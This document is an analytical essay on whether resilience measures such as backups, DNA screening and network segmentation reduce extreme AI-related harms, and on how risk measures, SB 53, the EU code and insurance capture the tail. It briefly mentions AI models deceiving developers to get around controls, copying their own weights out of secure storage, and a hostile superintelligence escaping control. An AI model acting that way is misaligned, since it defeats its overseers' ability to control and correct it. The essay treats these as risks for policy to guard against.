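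Some evidence suggests that cyber defences are also weaker against serious attackers. In a Google study covered by *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, asking users to confirm a login on their own device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks, so the share that got through was four times as high for targeted attacks. Computer Weekly also reports that prompt patching helped less with the most severe class of software flaws, probably because attackers exploit them sooner. Neither result concerns the size of the eventual loss, so they only make it less likely that these defences reduce harms of all sizes evenly. Testing this directly would take far more data. Only one event in 31,600 exceeds 1,000 on the baseline curve, so researchers would have to observe hundreds of thousands of events to see whether a measure had halved the number above that level.

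Studies of backups come closer to measuring the size of losses. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) analysed 481 ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, using cases from the Dutch police and a company that helps victims respond. About a quarter of the victims paid. Fully recoverable backups made payment much less likely, but partly working or destroyed backups made no detectable difference compared with having none. The University of Twente's *UT maps decision making processes of victims of ransomware*, which describes an analysis of 481 attacks from the same kinds of sources, reports that fully recoverable backups made payment up to 27.4 times less likely.

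One firm in Meurs and colleagues' data had no backups and paid a ransom of about €10,000 in 2021. The attackers then demanded another €1.3 million, claiming the price was per server. The firm refused and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery. The ransom can therefore be a small part of the loss, so how often victims pay is a poor measure of how much backups save.

Sophos' *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes*, a security company's survey of 2,974 professionals whose organisations had been attacked, found that the total cost of recovery was eight times as high when the attackers had also compromised the backups. If safe backups divided every loss by eight, they would lower the probability of exceeding any high level on the baseline curve by about 96%. That estimate is surely too high, because attackers skilled enough to reach the backups probably did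 more damage elsewhere too, and no backup can restore the secrecy of stolen data.

Results from one organisation may also not carry over to a whole society. A firm restores its systems with the help of outside specialists, suppliers and electricity, and a large enough attack would disrupt those as well. The *International AI Safety Report* describes how, after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly but flights remained delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. So a measure that divides a local loss by eight might divide a national loss by only two.

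The result for rehearsals is more modest, and it shows how easy it is to confuse the operations in a study. Recamara's *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* describes Marsh McLennan data in which firms that ran exercises and simulated breaches were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. A rehearsed response starts after the attackers are in, so it should reduce losses more than the number of attacks. But "material" implies a minimum loss. On the baseline curve, absorbing a tenth of that minimum from each loss would reduce the number of material events by 13% without preventing a single attack, and would make almost no difference to a loss a hundred times the minimum. The published figure is also consistent with the exercises preventing 13% of attacks outright, in which case the benefit would be the same at every size of loss.

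### Sorting the proposals

Resilience measures in the same standard category can perform different operations on the distribution of harm. The *International AI Safety Report* lists both contact tracing and network segmentation under "absorb" because both act during a shock. But contact tracing slows the growth of an outbreak and so tends to raise the exponent, while segmentation limits how far an intrusion can spread and so acts as a cap. Bernardi and colleagues recommend decoupled and redundant infrastructure together as a remedy for cyberattacks, but redundancy, such as a hospital's backup power, absorbs the first part of a loss, while decoupling comes closer to a cap.

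The next table sorts seven common proposals by what each mainly does to the distribution of harm. The biological measures and media literacy are sorted by how they work, not by data on their effect on large AI harms.

| Measure | Main operation | Where the effect on extreme harm could fade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patching | Fewer events | Attackers use flaws that no defender knows about |
| DNA synthesis screening | Fewer events | Attackers make DNA themselves or find a supplier that does not screen |
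| Cleaner indoor air | Higher exponent | The disease spreads by other routes |
| Backups | Smaller losses | Attackers reach the backups, or steal data |
| Network segmentation | Cap | All segments run the same vulnerable software |
| Stockpiles | Absorbing the first part of each loss | Supplies run out or do not match the threat |
| Media literacy | Smaller losses | Forgeries become too good for people to recognise |

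Synthesis screening is more likely to stop less capable attackers, so it may reduce the probability of the worst engineered pandemics by less than if it stopped the same number of attackers at random. How much less depends on whether the most capable attackers also cause the largest outbreaks, which is plausible but not certain. A highly contagious virus spreads on its own once released, so an unskilled attacker who obtains one could do as much harm as an expert. Screening is therefore more valuable against the most harmful attacks than a comparable filter would be against the most harmful burglaries or frauds, where the harm depends more closely on the criminal's skill.

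A stockpile's effect on the distribution can depend on when it is used. A warehouse with enough antibiotics for a million people absorbs the first million cases and is then empty. If health workers use the same supply around the first few cases, they may keep the outbreak from growing and so raise the exponent. A treatment that factories can keep producing for everyone reduces the deaths from an outbreak of any size by roughly the same proportion. Governments that count doses in storage measure only how many cases a stockpile can absorb.

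Filters and ventilation work against a new airborne virus on the day it appears, before anyone has identified it. This is partly why Buterin includes them in his combined defences against airborne disease. They would do nothing about a disease that spreads through water or insects, so the higher exponent applies only to airborne outbreaks, and the distribution of harm from other outbreaks stays the same.

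Media literacy should reduce how many people each deception fools. The nearest figure in the cyber studies is for security training at work, which was associated with a 1.76-fold lower likelihood of a claim, but training staff to spot phishing emails is a narrower task than teaching a population to judge what it sees. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* points out that none of the controls it reviews would stop a realistic fake video of a company's director, because the forger doesn't need to break into the network. Better forgeries would also undo the benefit of media literacy for both large and small deceptions.

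AI can also make the distribution of harm worse while these measures are being put in place. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* notes that harmful projects are hard to scale up because they need human labour, and that AI agents remove this bottleneck. The need for labour works somewhat like a cap, which cheap agents lift. The paper also warns that society becomes more exposed to a technology's failures once that technology is part of critical infrastructure. If the same AI system runs many networks that segmentation had separated, it can reconnect them.

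### A catastrophe from a separate source

All five operations act on events that belong to the same curve. Suppose now that there is also a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that has nothing to do with this curve, that is larger than any level considered here, and that none of these measures affects. The probability that a year's harm exceeds x is then very nearly

x^(−1.5) + 0.001.

Statisticians call this combination of two sources a mixture. At x = 10, the ordinary source contributes 3.2% to the annual probability of exceeding x and the separate source contributes 0.1%, so the measures still work much as before. The two contribute equally at 100. At 1,000, the ordinary source contributes only 0.003%, so the separate source accounts for about 97% of the total. Halving the number of ordinary events now lowers the probability of exceeding 1,000 by 1.5%, compared with 50% before. The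 cap at 500, which used to remove all harm above 1,000, now lowers that probability by 3%. Even if a society perfected all five operations, the probability would not fall below 0.1% a year.

The effect on expected harm is even larger. If the separate catastrophe causes one million units of harm, it raises the mean from 3 units a year to 1,003. Eliminating every ordinary harm would then reduce expected harm by 0.3%. The critics' conclusion follows if harm is distributed this way, as they describe.

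How far the critics are right depends on the share of extreme harm that comes from the separate source. If its yearly probability is q, that share is q / (q + x^(−1.5)). With q at 0.1%, the share is 97% at a level of 1,000. With q at one in a million, it is only 3%, and resilience could remove nearly all the risk of exceeding 1,000. But at a level of one million, the probability from the ordinary curve is only one in a billion, and even the smaller q accounts for 99.9% of the risk. So however unlikely the separate source is, it accounts for most of the risk at high enough levels of harm, provided that it can produce harms that large. The critics' case is therefore strongest for extinction and weakest for disasters with thousands of deaths.

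Other fields give some evidence that separate sources exist. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009) calls extreme events "dragon-kings" if they are too large for the power law that fits smaller events and arise through a different mechanism. In a composite material under constant stress, for example, tiny cracks release bursts of energy whose sizes follow a power law, but the final rupture releases many times more energy than the largest burst. Paris is a dragon-king among French cities, several times larger than the sizes of the others imply.

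Stock markets show how an analyst could miss such an event. In Sornette's example, a fall of 10% in one day happens about once in four years, or once in a thousand trading days. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen once in a billion trading days, or about four million years. Yet markets have crashed by that much or more many times in recent decades, because during a crash one large fall makes the next more likely. An analyst who studied only single days would therefore put the chance of a crash far too low, even with an accurate curve for single-day falls.

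Dragon-kings are not common everywhere. The attack of 11 September 2001, for example, lay on the same curve as other terrorist attacks. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, call their detection "a very delicate and difficult field", partly because there is so little data. These examples also don't establish the critics' stronger assumption that work on small events leaves the large ones unchanged. The rupture of a material begins with small cracks, and a market crash consists of daily falls that reinforce one another. Ruptures and crashes differ statistically from smaller events because feedback takes over, so a measure that prevented the cracks or interrupted the feedback could also prevent the catastrophe.

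Resilience measures can therefore reduce the risk even from a separate source. An engineered pandemic might be far worse than anything on the curve for natural epidemics, since somebody could design the pathogen to be both contagious and deadly. But clean air would slow it too, and screening might keep the attacker from obtaining the DNA, so the floor would fall along with the rest of the curve. A hostile superintelligence fits the critics' floor much better, because it could look for ways around each defence, and because patching and stockpiles have no obvious effect on whether anyone builds it.

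The 0.1% figure is itself an assumption about what resilience cannot do. At the level of 1,000, lowering it by about 3% would do as much good as eliminating every ordinary harm of that size. Refuges are one proposal for lowering the part of it that leads to extinction. For loss of control over AI, Gruetzemacher wants society to harden itself against the AI system and to prepare for the harm done by its own emergency response, which might include shutting down critical infrastructure. If hospitals and water supplies could survive such a shutdown, officials would be more willing to order one in time. The generator that barely helps in a three-month blackout might then help prevent a different kind of catastrophe, but only if officials notice the danger early enough and the AI system has not already spread beyond the infrastructure they can switch off.

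## Risk measures that miss the extreme tail

A government that funds resilience will want to measure whether the spending is effective. Some of the most common risk measures hardly respond to changes in the far tail, so a programme can improve them a great deal while leaving the worst outcomes as likely as before. Bank regulators learned this from the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and changed the measure they use. Several AI laws and indices have a similar weakness.

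### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Value-at-risk is the loss that will not be exceeded with a stated probability. For annual losses at the 99% level, it is the smallest x for which

P(loss > x) ≤ 1%.

Value-at-risk at the 99% level is the annual loss that is exceeded, on average, in at most one year out of 100. It is the same whether the loss in that year is slightly larger or destroys the country. Expected shortfall at the 99% level is the average loss in the worst 1% of years, so it does depend on how bad those years are.

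The two measures can rank resilience programmes in opposite orders. Suppose that each year brings a 10% chance of a loss of 10 and a 0.1% chance of a loss of 1,000,000, and that the two never happen in the same year. The mean loss is 1 + 1,000 = 1,001. Losses above 10 occur in only 0.1% of years, so 99% value-at-risk is 10. The worst 1% of years consists of the 0.1% with the extreme loss and another 0.9% with a loss of 10, so expected shortfall is

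(0.1% × 1,000,000 + 0.9% × 10) / 1% = 100,009.

Programme A halves the moderate loss, and Programme B halves the chance of the extreme loss. Programme C halves the moderate loss but raises the chance of the extreme loss to 0.9%. This might happen if a country relied on a single AI system for all its network defence, and that system stopped routine attacks well but could fail everywhere at once.

| | 99% value-at-risk | Mean loss | 99% expected shortfall |
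| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No programme | 10 | 1,001 | 100,009 |
| Programme A | 5 | 1,000.5 | 100,004.5 |
| Programme B | 10 | 501 | 50,009.5 |
| Programme C | 5 | 9,000.5 | 900,000.5 |

An official who looks only at value-at-risk would think that A halved the risk and B achieved nothing, although B prevents a thousand times as much expected loss as A does. They would also rate C as highly as A, even though C makes the mean loss nine times as large.

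A stricter level, such as 99.95%, doesn't solve the problem. Value-at-risk at that level is 1,000,000 without a programme. It is still 1,000,000 if a programme cuts the chance of the extreme loss from 0.1% to 0.06%, but falls to 10 if the programme cuts the chance to 0.05%. By this measure, a 40% reduction in the chance of the extreme loss has no benefit, and a 50% reduction appears to eliminate that loss.

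Less extreme distributions show the same pattern. On the Pareto curve with an exponent of 1.5, 99% value-at-risk is about 21.5. Absorbing the first 10 units of each loss lowers it by 46%, although the far tail hardly changes. Capping every loss at 500 removes the far tail but doesn't change value-at-risk. Expected shortfall is a fairer comparison, but it falls by roughly 15% in both cases, so it does not distinguish the change that removes the far tail from the one that leaves it nearly intact.

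### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions that a good measure should meet. If one risk causes at least as much loss as another in every outcome, its measure should be at least as high. Adding a certain loss should raise the measure by that amount, and doubling every loss should double it. The fourth condition, subadditivity, requires that the measure for two risks together be no larger than the sum of their separate measures:

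ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Expected shortfall meets all four, but value-at-risk can fail the last. Suppose ten ministries each oversee one AI system, and each system has an independent 0.6% chance per year of causing a loss of 1,000. Since 0.6% is below 1%, each system's 99% value-at-risk is zero, and every ministry can truthfully report that figure. But the chance that at least one system fails is 5.8%, so the government as a whole has a value-at-risk of 1,000. Expected shortfall is 600 for each system, so it doesn't disappear when the government divides up the risk.

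Researchers disagree about how often this matters in practice. Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity re–examined*, found that value-at-risk is subadditive in most practical applications, and saw no reason to replace it on grounds of coherence alone. For losses with Pareto tails, whether it is subadditive depends on the tail exponent, a. The sum of two independent losses exceeds a high level about twice as often as each loss alone does, because one large loss is usually enough. The value-at-risk of the sum is therefore about 2^(1/a) times that of each loss, and subadditivity fails if this factor is above 2. The factor is 1.65 for the terrorism exponent of 1.38, but 2.7 for an exponent of 0.7, which is roughly that of epidemics. Market returns usually have exponents well above 1, so the 2005 finding, though reassuring for banks, may not apply to pandemics.

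### Why bank rules changed

The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks should hold against losses. Before the financial crisis, its rules for trading losses relied on 99% value-at-risk over ten days. In its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), the Committee concluded that this measure couldn't capture tail risk and had encouraged banks to take more of it. For example, a trader can sell protection against an event with a 0.5% chance of happening, collect a fee nearly every time, and add nothing to the bank's 99% value-at-risk.

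In January 2016, the Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* replaced 99% value-at-risk with 97.5% expected shortfall, and the Committee kept the change when it revised the standard in 2019. It chose the lower percentage so that the new measure would capture about as much risk as the old one. For a bell curve the two almost coincide, at 2.34 standard deviations for expected shortfall and 2.33 for value-at-risk. For a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1.5, expected shortfall is 63% higher, so banks with heavy-tailed positions need more capital.

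The change withstands the objection from Danielsson and colleagues reasonably well, because the Committee's main complaint was that value-at-risk does not measure the size of the worst losses, and this is true even where value-at-risk is subadditive.

### The limits of expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is infinite whenever the mean is infinite, as it is for the heaviest Pareto tails. Capping harm makes expected shortfall finite, but its value then depends heavily on the cap. For the epidemic curve with an exponent of 0.7 and a cap of 8 billion deaths, 99% value-at-risk is about 720,000 deaths and expected shortfall is about 38 million. Halving the cap lowers expected shortfall to about 30 million but does not change value-at-risk.

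Expected shortfall is also hard to estimate from a short record. The Basel Committee expected it to give banks more stable results, with less sensitivity to outliers. That may be true for trading positions with years of daily prices, but not for rare catastrophes. Suppose an analyst has 100 years of data from the two-loss example. In about 90% of such records, the extreme loss never appears and the estimate of 99% expected shortfall is 10. If it appears once, the estimate is 1,000,000. The true value is 100,009, and no record of that length can produce an estimate close to it. Even with 1,000 years of data, the chance of missing the extreme loss is still 37%.

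Finally, calculating expected shortfall requires a number for the loss from extinction. One could use the 8 billion people alive today, or a much larger number that includes future generations. The choice greatly changes the result but often doesn't change which programme is better. In the two-loss example, halving the chance of the extreme loss prevents more expected loss than eliminating every moderate loss as long as the extreme loss is above 2,000, so the comparison doesn't require settling the value of future generations. Some people argue for precaution by treating extinction as infinitely bad, but expected shortfall is then infinite both before and after Programme B, so it doesn't show that the chance of extinction has halved.

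Bank regulators supplement historical data with other safeguards. They proposed basing expected shortfall on the 12 months that would have been worst for a bank's current positions, in a period going back at least to 2005. Where data on a source of risk are too poor for a model, the bank must hold extra capital based on a stress scenario. They also planned a cruder check that compares a trading desk's required capital with the desk's overall size. If the capital looked too small, the desk could lose permission to use its own model, whatever the model's results.

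Scenarios are more than a stopgap, because Artzner and colleagues showed that scenario-based methods can produce every coherent measure. Such a measure is, in effect, the highest expected loss across several sets of probabilities. If experts put the yearly chance of the extreme loss at 0.001%, 0.1% and 1%, the expected losses are 11, 1,001 and 10,001, and the measure is 10,001. Programme A lowers it by only 0.5, while Programme B lowers it to 5,001 if it halves the chance under every assumption. This approach seems better suited to AI than an expected shortfall computed from incident records, because experts who disagree by orders of magnitude can still use it. But the most pessimistic estimate determines the result, so someone has to decide which estimates are worth including.

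### Legal thresholds for catastrophe

Value-at-risk fixes a probability and reports a loss, while a legal threshold fixes a loss and is used to determine whether an event could exceed it. Neither takes into account how far the loss could exceed that level.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer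 or user. This definition puts an incident that seriously injures 51 people in the same class as human extinction.

The line is somewhat arbitrary. An earlier draft put it at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. If AI-assisted attacks followed the terrorism curve, moving the line from 100 deaths to 50 would make "catastrophes" 2.6 times as common without any change in the attacks.

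If a resilience programme stopped every event with between 50 and 1,000 deaths but no larger ones, then on the terrorism curve it would eliminate 98% of the events above 50 deaths and prevent about 68% of the deaths they cause. For pandemics, with an exponent of 0.7 and a cap at 8 billion deaths, it would still eliminate 88% of the events but prevent less than 1% of the expected deaths. A government that counted catastrophes would judge the programme very successful in both cases. That count is a tolerable guide to the share of deaths prevented for terrorism, but it is nearly useless for pandemics.

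A low threshold makes sense, though, because SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, and a threshold near extinction would produce no reports until it was too late. Developers must also report, even if nobody has been hurt, when a model deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such reports could reveal a change in the extreme tail years before any death toll did.

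The definition of "systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act contains no comparable number. It covers risks that arise from the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. It too would put a large but survivable accident in the same class as extinction. Companies may use the European AI Office's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, they should divide each systemic risk into tiers, which must reflect what a model can do and may also take estimates of harm into account.

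A company that follows the code must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each risk, but it can choose the format. A probability distribution would show whether the tail had changed. The code also allows a label such as "moderate" or "critical", or a grid that pairs a probability such as "unlikely" with an impact such as "high". On such a grid, halving the probability of extinction might still leave it rated "unlikely".

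The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend more on the type of harm than on the number of victims. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Breaches include a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of secure storage. As in California, reporting such an incident could give early warning of catastrophes that have no counterpart among ordinary harms. The reporting criteria are still open to interpretation, and the law firm Latham & Watkins lists them among the code's unresolved questions.

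Both sets of rules are mostly about prevention. If a country installed air-cleaning equipment in every school and office, a company might lower its estimate of how severe an engineered pandemic would be, but a tier based only on the model's capabilities would stay the same.

### Indicators of a resilient society

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* tries to measure society rather than the AI model. It sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as population health and reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what a country can use right after a shock, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as screening DNA orders and training cybersecurity staff.

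A trial on Australia shows how hard the results are to interpret. The country has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An international index puts it in the top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of government bodies met the required practices in 2024. It ranks second in the world on a measure of biological research safety, but it scores 50% and doesn't require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Such rankings only compare countries with one another, so even the top countries could be badly prepared. One entry is a B− from the AI model Claude, which graded Australia's plan for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents against a NATO standard.

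The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* gives Australia no overall score, partly because there is no baseline for adequate resilience. This is sensible, because an overall score would have to combine hospital beds, which limit harm only until they are full, with DNA screening, which may prevent an attack of any size. A country could then raise its score by buying beds without making the worst pandemics less likely. Separate indicators avoid this problem, but they measure what a country has put in place, and nobody has established how much each item affects harm.

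The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. It leaves out loss of control over AI because the concepts needed to assess how well a society could handle it are still underdeveloped. The omission is understandable, but a country could do well on every indicator without having prepared for the scenario that critics of resilience worry about most.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, the 2026 extension, partly fills this gap. It assesses companies that deploy AI agents on 16 indicators, including how widely agents operate in critical settings, how quickly the company can halt them and whether it has fixed limits on their capabilities in advance. In a trial on Microsoft, the researchers searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 passages. They found weak coverage of red lines that the company commits to in advance, and of obligations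 to shut systems down in an emergency. Counting mentions of risk thresholds would have made this coverage look strong, because they produced 25 matches, more than any other indicator.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* treats the results as a profile of what Microsoft discloses, which may differ from what it does. It also proposes checking whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents. This would be worth doing, but incident databases mostly record small incidents, so an indicator could pass the test and have no connection to the extreme tail.

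### Insurance limits and exclusions

Insurance premiums may not reflect the most extreme losses. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, but policies normally have a maximum payout, and many exclude whole classes of events, such as war. An insurer therefore has little financial reason to price losses beyond those limits.

In the two-loss example, an insurer that covered everything would need to charge 1,001 a year before costs and profit. If it capped payouts at 1,000, it would need to charge only 2. Either programme would lower this premium to 1.5, although B prevents a thousand times as much harm as A. If the policy excluded the extreme event, the premium would be 1. Programme A would halve it, and Programme B would not change it.

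A company that followed these price signals would invest in reducing moderate harms. That is reasonable for the company, which can't lose more than it owns, but society bears the rest of the loss. Research that judges defences by the size of insurance payouts also misses the most extreme harms, because no policy could pay out after human extinction and premiums therefore can't reflect its cost.

Governments can ask insurers to estimate losses that their usual risk measures miss. For its Atlanta car-bomb scenario, the US terrorism insurance programme asked insurers for figures on property damage, lost business and workers' compensation. But the instructions quoted by Carpenter and colleagues allow insurers to assume that compensation claims are limited to medical expenses. The resulting estimate is useful for an insurance programme but covers only part of the harm from such an attack.

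### Measuring the mechanism

None of these measures would reliably detect a change in society's resilience to the worst events. The incident reports in California and the EU come closest to tracking the tail, but they track the behaviour of AI models rather than society's resilience. If a programme halved the probability that an engineered pandemic kills a billion people, casualty counts, insurance premiums and most indices would look the same the next year.

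A government could instead report the probability of harm above several levels, such as 1,000, a million and a billion deaths, list extinction separately, and give a range of expert estimates for each. This would prevent progress at one level from hiding a lack of progress at another. But the estimates for the highest levels would be little more than informed opinion, and officials would have an incentive to pick optimistic experts.

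Testing how a resilience measure works is more promising when its mechanism is known. Inspectors could send every DNA supplier disguised orders for harmless stand-ins for dangerous sequences and publish the share that passed screening. Engineers could measure how much filters and ventilation reduce airborne particles in a sample of buildings, and epidemiologists could calculate how much this would slow an outbreak. A country could rehearse restarting its power grid with its main software suppliers offline. These tests give answers within months and don't require a catastrophe. Each still requires assumptions about the attacker, which are hardest to make for a hostile superintelligence.

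## Black swans and ruin

Expected shortfall and similar measures treat extinction as a very large loss, which a government can weigh against smaller ones. Some people think that extreme risks require a different kind of policy. They draw mainly on Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability. Taleb argues that the most important events are unforeseeable, and that no recovery is possible from some losses. These two ideas are easy to confuse. The second is the better argument for prevention, while the first also gives some support to resilience.

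### Black swans and foreseen disasters

In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan*, Taleb defines a black swan as an event that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, that has an extreme impact, and that people afterwards invent explanations for, making it look predictable. The same event can be a black swan for some observers and not others, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 were for the victims but not for the hijackers. Surprise can also be part of the cause. Taleb argues that if officials had taken such an attack seriously the day before, airliners would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attack would have failed.

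In *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, Barth and Schreft (2025) distinguish black swans from other large events more sharply than Taleb does. They call a large event a white swan if people know that it can happen and roughly how likely it is, and a grey swan if they know that it can happen but not how likely it is. A black swan lies outside the common understanding of what is possible. A once-in-a-century flood is a white swan under these definitions, because engineers know about it and can estimate its frequency. Other events are harder to label. Barth and Schreft count COVID-19 as a black swan, while Taleb called it a white one because a pandemic was sure to come eventually.

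Most of the AI catastrophes in this debate are grey swans. Researchers have described engineered pandemics and takeovers by misaligned AI in detail, and they disagree widely about the odds. A takeover could still involve a black swan if the AI used a method nobody had imagined.

### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue for severe limits on genetically modified crops. Their reasoning, which would apply to foreseen disasters too, has four steps:

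- Ruin is an absorbing barrier, meaning that a process that reaches it stops there for good. A gambler who has lost everything can't return to the table, and an extinct species can't recover.
- Small chances of ruin accumulate. If each exposure carries a probability p, the chance of ruin within n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, that is 9.5% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000.
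- Evidence of ruin arrives too late, because the event that would prove the danger is the one that nobody survives.
- The cost of ruin is effectively infinite, since the loss lasts for all future time. No finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it.

When harm stays local and people can recover, Taleb and colleagues recommend ordinary risk management, which weighs costs against benefits, mitigates harm and offsets losses. They oppose any action whose harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, unless it is nearly certain to be safe, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes it. They apply the first policy to small amounts of nuclear power, because the harm from an accident is local, and the second to genetically modified crops, because their genes can spread into wild plants everywhere.

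Applied to AI, this reasoning implies relying on resilience for moderate harms and on prevention for extreme ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, appeals to Taleb in this debate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related argument in international law. It argues that the alarm among AI experts is enough to establish "threats of serious or irreversible damage," the threshold for precaution in the Rio Declaration on the environment. Once that threshold is met, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rule is much milder than the one Taleb and colleagues propose. It takes costs into account, and DNA screening or a vaccine stockpile could satisfy it as easily as a ban.

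### Infinite costs

Treating extinction as an infinite loss rules out every option, not only the gambles it is meant to rule out, because infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is infinite. Building a superintelligence tomorrow, banning AI and doing nothing all leave some chance of extinction, if only from an asteroid, so all three have the same infinite expected loss.

Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But if a harm is infinite, no probability above zero is small enough to ignore. On the web page *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb rejects any comparison with Pascal's wager, which uses an infinite reward to justify belief in God. Unlike Pascal, Taleb and colleagues ask for a plausible way for harm to spread across the world, but in both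 arguments infinity makes even the smallest probability impossible to ignore.

The four steps also conflict with one another. The loss from ruin is infinite only if ruin cuts off an endless future. If humanity faces a constant 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin every year, it will survive for 10,000 more years on average. Humanity would then lose about 10,000 years of history if ruin came today, which is an enormous but finite loss.

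Treating ruin as a finite loss is enough for much of the argument. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths. Another repair is to rank policies by their probability of ruin and consider other consequences only to break ties. This produces a usable ranking, although society would have to accept any other loss for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in that probability. Prevention would also lose its special status, because a resilience measure and a ban that each lowered the probability of ruin by 1% would rank equally.

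### Ruin from restrictions

Lusk (2014), in *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle*, likens the case against modified crops to an experiment without a control group, a point he credits to the writer Stuart Hayashi. The crops should be judged by how risky they are compared with other ways of growing food. Taleb and colleagues had already dismissed famine as a reason to accept them, comparing that argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. Their answer is good if the alternative carries no risk of ruin, but it is weaker for AI, which might help to prevent other catastrophes, for example by speeding up vaccine development.

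Suppose, with invented numbers, that other dangers give humanity a 0.1% chance of ruin every year. Building a superintelligence adds a one-off 5% chance of ruin, but if it goes well, it cuts the yearly risk to 0.01%. Over a century, the chance of ruin is 9.5% if nobody ever builds it and 5.9% if somebody builds it now. If ten years of research would lower the one-off risk to 1%, waiting until then to build it lowers the century's total to 2.9%. Counting the risks on both sides can therefore favor a long delay over both a permanent ban and building immediately.

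### When small risks accumulate

The accumulation result is correct for a constant risk. If the risk changes over time, ruin becomes certain only if the yearly probabilities add up to infinity. The table compares three cases that all have a 1% risk in the first year.

| Yearly risk of ruin | Ruin within 100 years | Ruin within 1,000 years | Ruin eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Certain |
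| Falls to 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 5% | 7% | Certain |
| Halves every year | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the middle row, ruin is certain in theory, but the chance of it is still only about 13% after a million years.

Which row AI resembles depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from building the first superintelligence before anybody knows how to align it, the risk could peak and then fall. The critics' argument would still hold without accumulation in that case, since a single 5% chance of extinction is bad enough. If every new generation of models brings a fresh risk, or more and more people become able to build a dangerous model, accumulation applies in full. Resilience could then matter a good deal, because a society that learns from the incidents it survives can lower the yearly risk.

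The formula also assumes that the risk is real. Suppose an activity is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 1-in-5,000 risk of ruin each time. The first exposure still has a 1-in-10,000 risk on average, but the chance of ruin after 10,000 exposures is 43%, not 63%, and it never passes 50%. Surviving is some evidence of safety, though very little at first. After ten exposures, the probability that the activity is safe has risen from 50% to only 50.05%. This supports the warning by Taleb and colleagues that a few successes show almost nothing.

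### Late evidence and global harm

Proof of extinction would come too late to act on, but other evidence, such as tests of DNA screening and reports of deceptive models, can arrive earlier. Taleb and colleagues accept some evidence of this sort, since they think scientists can establish whether a harm could spread globally by studying how a system is connected. Their argument is therefore a strong objection to waiting for casualties, but not to testing.

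They are less willing to defer to specialists, and write that asking a biologist about the risk of modified crops is like asking a carpenter about roulette because the wheel is made of wood. The statistician Gelman (2015) liked this analogy. It is fair for how risk accumulates, which is a question of probability. But whether a modified crop or an AI system could cause ruin at all is a question of biology or computer science.

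The step from global harm to ruin is the weakest part of the argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists several barriers between a dangerous capability and permanent harm. A misaligned system may lack the permissions it needs, its developer may never deploy it, and others may contain the failure. Even a widespread catastrophe may leave enough people, knowledge and infrastructure for recovery. COVID-19, for example, spread around the world without bringing humanity close to extinction.

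A pandemic that killed a billion people would fit neither of the two classes that Taleb and colleagues describe, because it would not be local and would very probably not be ruin. Much of the tail may consist of such events. On the epidemic curve with an exponent of 0.7, about two thirds of the expected deaths come from epidemics that are among the worst 1% but leave survivors, who would need food, power and medical care. Counting future generations would increase extinction's share of the expected harm. The argument from ruin is therefore strongest for extinction and other permanent losses, and applies much less to the rest of the tail.

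### Why surprise also favours resilience

If nobody can foresee the worst events, a list of named threats will miss them. Taleb's example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War along the route of the previous German invasion. The next time, the German army went around them. Taleb therefore advises people to focus less on improving their predictions and more on surviving prediction errors, a theme he developed in a later book, *Antifragile*.

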